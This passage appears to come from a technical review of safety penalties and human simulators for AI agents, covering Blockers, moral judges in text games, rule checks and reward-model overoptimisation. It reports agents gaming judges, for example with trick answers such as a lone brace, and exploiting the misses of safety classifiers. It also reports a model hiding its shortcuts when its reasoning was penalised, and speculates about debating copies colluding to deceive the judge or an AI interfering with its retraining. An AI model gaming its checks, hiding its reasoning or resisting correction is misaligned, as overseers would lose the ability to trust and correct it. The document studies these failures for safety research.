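The researchers estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. They concluded that their version of the method wouldn't scale to more complex environments.

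The penalty can also make examples harder to collect. In Space Invaders, agents that lost reward for shooting the left barrier stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that labelling enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. Another way to get examples is to ask people to label hypothetical behaviour, as Reddy and colleagues did.

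### Looking several steps ahead

A Blocker that judges one action at a time can't prevent a crash when the mistake that causes it comes long before. To address this, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained four Blockers and a model of how the environment responds to actions. Before each action, their system predicts the next several steps and averages the Blockers' estimates of the danger at each step. If the average for any step is too high, a planner substitutes a safer action.

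The agent's penalty depends on p, the average of the four Blockers' estimates of danger. It is c₁p when p is below a chosen bound and c₂p when p is above it, with c₂ much larger than c₁. Averaging the estimates is less cautious than using the highest one.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on five simulated control tasks. In two of them, a puck had to reach a target without touching a barrier. One puck could stop immediately, while the other needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed. The comparison system worked like that of Saunders and colleagues but used the same Blockers and planner as the new system. It protected the first puck but not the second, and it also failed in the other three tasks. The new system, which looked ahead, caused almost no catastrophes with either puck.

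The researchers also tried blocking without a penalty. The agents' results varied more, and the agents never settled on the best policy. Blocking prevents an accident, but without a penalty the agent has less reason to learn to avoid the danger. Lowering the bound made the penalty more cautious, but beyond some point this only slowed learning and didn't reduce catastrophes any further.

Labelling took three hours for the simpler tasks and five for those with a four-legged robot. Each label took about a tenth of a second, because the person only had to mark contact with an obstacle or boundary. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor can anticipate an obvious harm several steps before it happens, but it doesn't test harms that a person wouldn't notice even afterwards.

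### Interventions in current robotics

Robotics researchers still train agents on human interventions, and some use the interventions directly instead of training a Blocker. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for teaching robots to handle objects, penalises the steps just before a person takes over. The last step gets the largest penalty because it is the most likely to have caused the problem. Only the first few interventions in each attempt carry a penalty. This limit keeps penalties from outweighing the reward for finishing the task, but it also means that later interventions add no penalty.

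People don't always intervene consistently. *GAINS* (2026) handles this by estimating the range of results each action might have and favouring actions whose bad results are least bad. This resembles Cohen and Hutter's worst-case reasoning, applied to the risk that a person will intervene.

In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned intervention agent takes over more of the person's role. It decides when to take control, what to do and when to hand control back, and it keeps learning as the robot learns. A person can still take over as a last resort. Continued learning might have helped in Road Runner, where the Blocker stayed fixed while the game-playing agent found new ways to die, but somebody would still have had to recognise the new deaths as mistakes.

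### Moral judgement in text adventures

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model of moral judgement could restrain agents in 25 text adventures, games in which the player reads a description and types a command. These games often reward bad conduct. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by the researchers' standards.

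To measure the agents' behaviour, a team of students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. They marked every morally significant event and gave it a severity from 1 to 3.

The model that judged actions during play had no access to these annotations. It was a language model trained on short everyday scenarios with moral labels, and its only input was the agent's command, written as a sentence beginning with "I". It had no information about, for example, whether an object the agent tried to take belonged to somebody.

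The agent estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. If the model's immorality score for an action exceeds a threshold, the main method subtracts 10 from that estimate, which in effect bans the action. A second method subtracts 0.5 from the reward after the agent has acted, which is closer to the penalty formula. The researchers also ran both methods using the annotations as a perfect judge. "Immorality" in the table is the total severity of the harmful actions in one episode.

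| Method | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Model lowers the action's estimated value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Model lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Perfect judge lowers the action's estimated value | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Perfect judge lowers the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The main method reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, even though the model was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard test of moral judgement.

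Lowering the reward left 40% of the immorality in place, even with a perfect judge. An agent has to try an action before it can learn from the lower reward, and a penalty of 0.5 points may be too small to outweigh what the action earns. Even a perfect judge is therefore not enough if λ is too small.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting an amount proportional to the model's score, with no threshold. Immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%. They attribute this to the many small errors in the model's scores, which a threshold removes. The "max" in the penalty formula likewise removes such errors for outputs that score above τ.

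The penalty might reduce progress more for a better player. These agents completed less than 4% of each game. The expert walkthroughs completed every game and had an average immorality of 14.12, although their writers avoided most unnecessary harm. An agent that could finish the games would face many more situations in which progress requires an action the model penalises.

The annotators had read the code, so they knew about consequences that a single command doesn't reveal. The gap between the model and the perfect judge therefore includes some harms that the model could not have detected. But the annotators could only mark harms they recognised, so any they overlooked are missing from all of these figures.

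### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

Pan and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games in which the agent picks each action from a list. Annotations record deception, killing, attempts to gain power and other misconduct. According to *AI Deception*, agents trained by reinforcement learning without safeguards achieved the most goals and behaved worst. Pan and colleagues then trained agents with an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts several kinds of harm. When a prediction crosses its threshold, the agent's estimate of the action's value falls by a fixed amount.

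Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated this on ten of the games. They compared it with a method that leaves the trained agent unchanged and blends its choices with those of a harm classifier during play. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations |
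|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then blended equally with a classifier | 15.6 | 100 |
| Follows a classifier alone | 11.9 | 95 |

The artificial conscience removed about 90% of the violations beyond those of a random agent, and the agent scored only 7% fewer points. Blending reduced violations slightly further, but the agent lost almost half its points. Blending's main advantage is that developers can change what they discourage without retraining the agent. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between games.

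Each blended agent targeted one kind of violation, and its effect on that kind was often much larger than the table's average over all kinds. For example, following the killing classifier reduced killing from 162 to 50. But penalising one harm can push an agent towards another. Killing and physical harm tended to fall as deception and spying rose, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a worse one.

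Mujtaba and colleagues tuned their classifiers to avoid missing harms, which caused many false alarms. The classifier for stealing caught 97.6% of thefts, but judging by its reported scores, only about 6% of the actions it flagged were thefts. The researchers think false alarms matter less in these games than missed harms, but the false alarms may still explain part of the lost points.

As in the text adventures, the benchmark counts only the violations that its annotators marked. An agent could freely commit any harm they missed and still look well behaved.

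### Several weak overseers

The text game on which Overman and Bayati tested their self-adjusting λ also comes from MACHIAVELLI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played it by giving each available action a value U(a) from 0 to 10. The five overseers, all instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions on the same scale. If qᵢ(a) is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the safest action available, the penalty is

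Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

and the agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a).

Suppose all five overseers rate the safest action 8. If two of them rate a theft 3 and the others rate it 8, then Δ is 10. An unusually kind action that all five rate 10 also has a Δ of 10, because Δ counts differences in either direction. The one-sided penalty based on H(x) wouldn't apply to the kind action.

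| Rule | Avoidable violations (share of steps) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In this game, a target of 15% cut violations by about two-fifths without lowering the agent's reward. Reducing them further, with a target of 5%, lowered the reward by more than a quarter.

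Overman and Bayati also prove that a λ of B/κ is always enough to rule out harm, where B is the most that any action's value can exceed that of the safest action, and κ is the smallest penalty score Δ of any harmful action. If B is 6 and κ is 3, a λ of 2 is enough. If the overseers barely notice one harmful action and κ is 0.1, the guarantee requires a λ of 60, which would also rule out nearly every harmless action. If they score a harmful action exactly like the safest one, Δ is zero and no λ can stop an agent that prefers it. The SmartVault's screen would be such an action for overseers who judge only the video.

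The experiment couldn't have revealed a harm of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations using the benchmark's categories instead of its human annotations, and those counts also determined the safest action and the changes to λ. Any violation Claude missed would have counted as good behaviour throughout. The agent also didn't train on the penalty, so it couldn't have learned what the overseers miss.

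### When a program can check the action

Some objections can be detected without a model of human judgement. In *RLVP*, a program checks each action against fixed rules, such as bans on deleting important files or acting before a required check. It penalises actions that break a rule and gives a small reward for doing what a rule requires. The agent still earns its main reward for completing the task.

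On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on results broke the rules in almost every episode. With the penalties, agents broke the rules in very few episodes, and task success stayed high.

In a harder test, agents typed real commands into a computer system. The penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Penalised agents also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so violations didn't fall just because the agents did less. But agents completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so this test is weak evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance.

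Rules can still miss things. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), agents in a survival game lose 10 points for each harmless creature they kill. The program detects deaths by comparing the creatures before and after each step, because the game's own list of achievements would have missed every killing after the first.

*RLVP* also directly compares a rule with a learned judge. The judge was a copy of the small language model being trained, and its objections carried the same penalty as the rule's. In an accuracy test, the judge caught every violation, and 94% of its objections were correct.

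| Source of the penalty | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.38 | 33% |
| Learned judge, updated along with the agent | 0.94 | 0% |
| Learned judge, kept fixed | 0.93 | 0% |

The paper attributes the result to the judge's false alarms, since the fixed judge did no better than the one that changed with the agent. Each version had only three runs, and results with the rule varied widely, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A larger model trained on human verdicts might also do better than a small model judging its own work.

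The judge did particularly badly on rules that depend on earlier events. It rarely detected when an agent overwrote a file it hadn't read, even when given the rules. A program can easily track which files an agent has read, so a rule can catch harms that a person watching might overlook, if someone thought to write it.

Rules worked less well when the difficulty was understanding what a customer wanted. In simulated airline bookings, general rules, such as confirming before a risky step, led agents to stop taking those steps. More specific rules avoided this but still did no better than training on results alone. A program can check whether a change to a booking is allowed, but not whether the customer meant to request it.

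The learned judge was better than the rules at recognising these failures in finished conversations. On a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 and the rules scored 0.23. But when the researchers used the judge's verdicts as a training signal, the agent's average reward fell from 0.01 to zero. Training on results alone raised the average reward from 0.09 to 0.50.

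## Whether the penalty holds when an agent is trained against it

In the airline-booking experiment, a judge that recognised failures well in finished conversations was useless as a training signal. Training changes which outputs the simulator has to judge. The penalty fails even with a perfect simulator if real people would miss the harm. A learned simulator also makes errors that no real person would, such as passing a story in which a man's eyes explode, and an agent may find these errors during training.

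### How selection magnifies a small error rate

Suppose that 10% of an agent's possible outputs are harmful, that these have the highest A(x), and that the human simulator wrongly approves 1% of them. One output in 1,000 is then a harm that keeps its full reward and outscores everything else. If the agent generates n outputs at random and picks the one with the highest reward, it picks a harmful one with probability

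1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Without the penalty, the probability is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table assumes that λ is large enough to rule out every output the simulator rejects.

| Outputs to choose from | Chance of picking a harm with the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

With 1,000 outputs to choose from, the agent picks a harmful one most of the time, even though the simulator still rejects 99% of harmful outputs. The penalty does help, because the agent has to search about 100 times as many outputs to reach the same level of danger, so choosing from 1,000 with the penalty is about as dangerous as choosing from 10 without it. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to choosing from more outputs, because it makes rewarded behaviour more common, and a rare mistake that earns a high reward can become frequent.

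The penalty is harder to exploit than an ordinary reward model in one respect. When a reward model supplies the whole goal, the agent gains from any overestimate, even of a good output. Under the penalty, an error matters only if it lifts an output towards or past τ. The agent also needs a reason to prefer the harmful output, such as when raising the unseen screen in the SmartVault scores higher than bolting the doors.

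Some errors are also easier to find than others. Suppose that the simulator's score is the real person's score plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation 1, and that τ is 0. An output that the person would rate −1 passes about 16% of the time, while one they would rate −3 passes about once in 740 times. A search would then mostly find borderline harms. Real errors don't always follow this pattern, since the exploding eyes were not a borderline injury.

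### Overoptimisation and ensembles

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained much smaller reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one. Because the gold model was correct by definition, the experiment isolates the small model's errors.

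They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. When they picked the best of n responses, the true score followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β, which corresponds to four times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

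Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger agent gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller agent's. This is some evidence against the worry that more capable agents always exploit a simulator more, although it comes mainly from comparing only two agents, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

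Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with ensembles of five reward models. They tried scoring each response by the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus an amount that grew with how much the models disagreed. In some tests they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree. When the agent picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the last two methods, which are more cautious, prevented overoptimisation. Averaging didn't when labels were flipped, since one badly mistaken model can raise the average.

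Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small penalty on divergence to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, and built ensembles of five models. In some ensembles the models were trained separately from the start, and in others they differed only in the last stage of training. The ensembles trained separately from the start worked better, because models that share their early training also share many errors. But even these ensembles didn't stop the agent from exploiting errors that all five models made.

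About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the preference data were in list form. After training against the ensemble, about half of the agent's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward came from general preferences, but became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. Taking the lowest of the five scores was generally worse than the other ways of combining them.

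Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles reveal uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. Training can push an agent towards responses that every model misjudges in the same direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this by proving that, as the number of models being averaged grows, their independent errors cancel out but the agent's behaviour converges on whatever their shared bias favours.

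### Which errors an agent finds first

An error does no harm in training if the agent never produces the output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied agents that solved mathematics problems while a language model judged their answers against a reference. Some judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers predicted that an agent would first exploit the trick with the highest exposure, defined as

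exposure = responses per training step × how often the agent uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it.

In a step of 256 responses, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and succeeds 60% of the time earns about three rewards, while one that appears in 0.5% and succeeds 90% of the time earns about one.

The 14 tricks in the study appeared in only 19 of the untrained agent's 174,760 responses, and agents trained from that starting point didn't learn to exploit any. The researchers therefore planted the tricks in some of the agent's earlier training data. Agents then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted tricks. The first trick they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

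A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether agents would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of the agent's answers correctly and another graded 93.3% correctly, but on hard problems agents exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace for 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares several responses to the same problem, and when the agent can't solve the problem, a successful trick may be the only response that earns a reward. Under the penalty, the danger may likewise be greatest on tasks where the agent can't find a harmless plan with a high A(x).

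Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens after developers fix one error. In four runs, a rule rejected one of the tricks, and each time the agent exploited another. In three of the four runs, exposure correctly predicted which one. Developers could also use exposure to decide which of a simulator's errors to fix first. They would multiply how often the agent produces each kind of harm by how often the simulator misses it. But exposure describes learning by trial and error, and an agent that can reason about the simulator might think of a trick it has never tried.

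### Jev under reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues looked for the same effect with safety judgements. On labelled responses, Jev's only confident errors were missed harms, many of which other classifiers also missed, so an agent had only one kind of confident error to exploit. A newer version of Jev made 29 of these errors, compared with 30 before.

For harmful prompts, the agent's reward was 1 − p, where p was Jev's estimate of the probability that the response was harmful. Two other models judged the responses without affecting the reward. One of them, Qwen3Guard, rated 10.3% of responses to these prompts as harmful in the first 50 training steps of one run and 3.0% in the second half. Harms that Jev confidently missed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses. Their share of the remaining harms rose from about 14% to 18% because the harms that Jev detected fell even faster.

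Confidently missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. So the agents didn't learn to exploit Jev's errors. However, the reward gave them no reason to help with harmful requests, since a refusal could earn nearly the maximum. The penalty is meant for cases where the agent's own rating favours some harmful outputs. In those cases, a harmful output that Jev missed would earn more than a harmless one, so the agent could learn to exploit Jev's errors.

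The form of the reward mattered a great deal. In one variant, a response earned 1 if p was below 50% and 0 otherwise. Another kept the probability and added a reward for helpful answers to other prompts. The table gives results for two runs of each with Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks are 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench test, and they succeeded 28.7% of the time before training.

| Reward for responses | Confidently missed harms, early and late in training | Successful attacks after training | Answers preferred to the original model's |
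|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48%, then 0.54%; 1.74%, then 1.30% | 4.0%; 15.3% | 22.7%; 34.1% |
| All or nothing | 2.41%, then 3.93%; 2.00%, then 3.74% | 16.3%; 16.7% | 27.5%; 33.9% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.25%, then 0.47%; 1.43%, then 0.47% | 1.7%; 3.3% | 59.4%; 53.2% |

With the all-or-nothing reward, confidently missed harm rose significantly in both runs. Successful attacks still became rarer, so developers who measured only attack success would have approved the reward. Only the version with the helpfulness reward made the model both safer and more helpful. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also became safer, but another language model's predictions of which answers people would prefer still slightly favoured those it gave before training.

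Lee and colleagues point out that the all-or-nothing reward gave the agent little to learn from. Training compared eight responses to each prompt, and for 92% of harmful prompts all eight earned the same reward. With Jev's probability as the reward, this happened for 70–75% of them. Another likely reason is that a response with a 49% chance of harm earned as much as one with a 1% chance, so the agent gained nothing by moving further from the boundary.

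The penalty falls between these two designs. Below τ, it shrinks as H(x) rises, but above τ the agent gains nothing by becoming safer. Lee and colleagues didn't test a reward of this shape, but their results suggest that developers should set τ where the simulator assigns a fairly high probability that an output is harmless, rather than a probability of 50%.

The outcome also depended on the judge. When WildGuard replaced Jev, the rate of confidently missed harms rose significantly in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%, according to one outside judge. Most of these responses began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so its labels showed no increase.

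The models were small, each was trained for only 300 steps, and their behaviour varied widely during training. In one run that used another language model's verdicts as the reward, attacks succeeded 73% of the time after 100 steps and 1.7% after 200. The outside judges also reported seven to nine times as many confidently missed harms as human labels supported.

### Pessimistic reward models

An ensemble becomes cautious only where its members disagree. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead train one reward model to distrust whatever a search would choose. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

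- The language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks its favourite.
- Training lowers the favourite's score relative to an ordinary response.
- Training also keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons it learned from.

Lowering a high score makes the model fit the data worse if human comparisons support that score, but a score with no support in the data can fall. The researchers tested this on summaries of online posts, with and without a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The table shows how often another language model preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people.

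| Reward model | With the penalty on divergence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a penalty on divergence, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while training against the pessimistic one worked well. But the pessimistic model's best result was hardly better than the ordinary model's best. This is evidence that pessimism can replace the penalty on divergence, but much weaker evidence that it produces better summaries. The models had only a billion parameters, and the judge that compared the summaries may have made errors.

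Xu, Kang and colleagues prove that the method does nearly as well as any comparable policy that the training data covers, provided the reward model can represent the true reward. The guarantee doesn't extend to behaviour that the data doesn't cover, even if that behaviour is excellent.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calculates a similarly cautious reward by taking the lowest reward given by any reward function within a certain distance of the learned one. This equals the learned reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's internal representation of a response moves in directions that are rare among ordinary responses.

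Developers could train a human simulator in either way. H(x) would then be low for outputs that a search favours but no human label supports, including many that the simulator would otherwise wrongly approve. It would also be low for good plans of a kind nobody has labelled.

### Limiting how far the agent moves

The usual way to prevent overoptimisation is to penalise divergence from the original model, as in the summary experiment. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping training early. The penalty kept the agent closer to the original model, but at any given distance from that model the true score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

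A limit on divergence also restricts some agents more than others. Picking the best of 10 random outputs has a divergence of about 2 bits. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is a missed harm that outscores the rest, this method picks such an output 1% of the time. An agent that learned to aim for such outputs could produce them about 29% of the time with the same divergence. To keep that agent to 1%, developers would have to limit the divergence to about 0.02 bits, which would leave it little room to learn anything else. Gao and colleagues also note that a small but well-aimed change can alter an agent's behaviour substantially.

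Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how large the limit should be. In their model, the most that optimisation can improve the average response is roughly

σ√(2·min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is how much the true quality of responses varies, K is the limit on divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches log(pM), moving further from the original model can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to show which responses are better. It can only expose the agent to more of the reward model's errors.

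Because of the logarithm, large increases in the number of labels bring much smaller gains. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the useful limit and increases the possible gain by only 41%. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern closely. However, Aouad and colleagues measured average quality, so their formula doesn't predict how many harms would get through at a given limit.

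### Retraining the simulator during use

Selection makes a simulator's errors more damaging, but it also makes them easier to find. In the example with 1,000 outputs, people would have to check about 3,000 random outputs to have a 95% chance of finding a missed harm. Once the agent always picks the best of 1,000, 63% of its choices are missed harms, and checking three gives the same chance. If people recognise the harm, they can label it and retrain the simulator to reject it.

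*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulations with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation became less severe with each round as the reward model learned from the agent's latest outputs, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. The most reliable approach was to restart the agent from the original model in every round so that it didn't carry over habits learned from an earlier reward model's mistakes, although this limited how much it could improve.

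No one can correct a new error until it appears. Waiting may be acceptable when the error is a bad summary, but not when it is a catastrophe. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues also suggest that correcting one error may only lead the agent to the next.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a plan in which developers train an AI system by having two copies of it debate, and a simulated human judge decides which copy wins. The plan adds a separate check, such as several more rounds of debate, for outputs where the stakes are particularly high.

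A commenter in an online discussion worried that real-world use would push the simulated people outside the situations they had learned from. Marie_DB, who worked on the sketch, replied that developers would keep the questions similar to those in training and continue training the system during use, and that they could also retrain the simulated judges. But she called the part of the argument about low-stakes use the weakest. The AI system might persuade people to abandon these arrangements, or interfere with the retraining.

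Marie_DB argued that debate could produce better labels than ordinary review, because the opposing copy can point out flaws that a person wouldn't have found but can still assess. Such labels could help with harms that an unaided person misses and with the simulator's own errors. She was unsure whether debate would favour honesty, and worried that the two copies might cooperate to deceive the judge.

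### Keeping a simulator out of training

Developers could instead use the human simulator only to check the finished agent. Training then gives the agent no reward for fooling it, so the simulator should miss harms at nearly the same rate as before.

The check works better if the simulator was trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained agents with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and with a general language model that was not trained on them. The general model revealed more overoptimisation. Lee and colleagues needed two outside judges to detect the problem with WildGuard, since only one showed an increase in missed harms.

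Penalising the information developers use to check a model can also make that information less useful. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which penalising a model's written reasoning made it mention shortcuts less often, although signs that it was taking them became more common.

Developers who keep the simulator out of training and use it only as a check give up the penalty's main purpose, which is to teach the agent to avoid harm. If the agent fails the check, they have to change something and train it again. Repeating this until an agent passes also selects for agents that pass the check, though much more weakly than training on thousands of the simulator's scores would.

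Suppose the check passes every good agent and 10% of bad ones, and developers keep training new agents until one passes. If half their attempts produce a bad agent, about 9% of the agents that pass will be bad. That share rises to 47% if nine in ten attempts produce a bad agent. A separate check is therefore most reliable when the training method already produces good agents most of the time.
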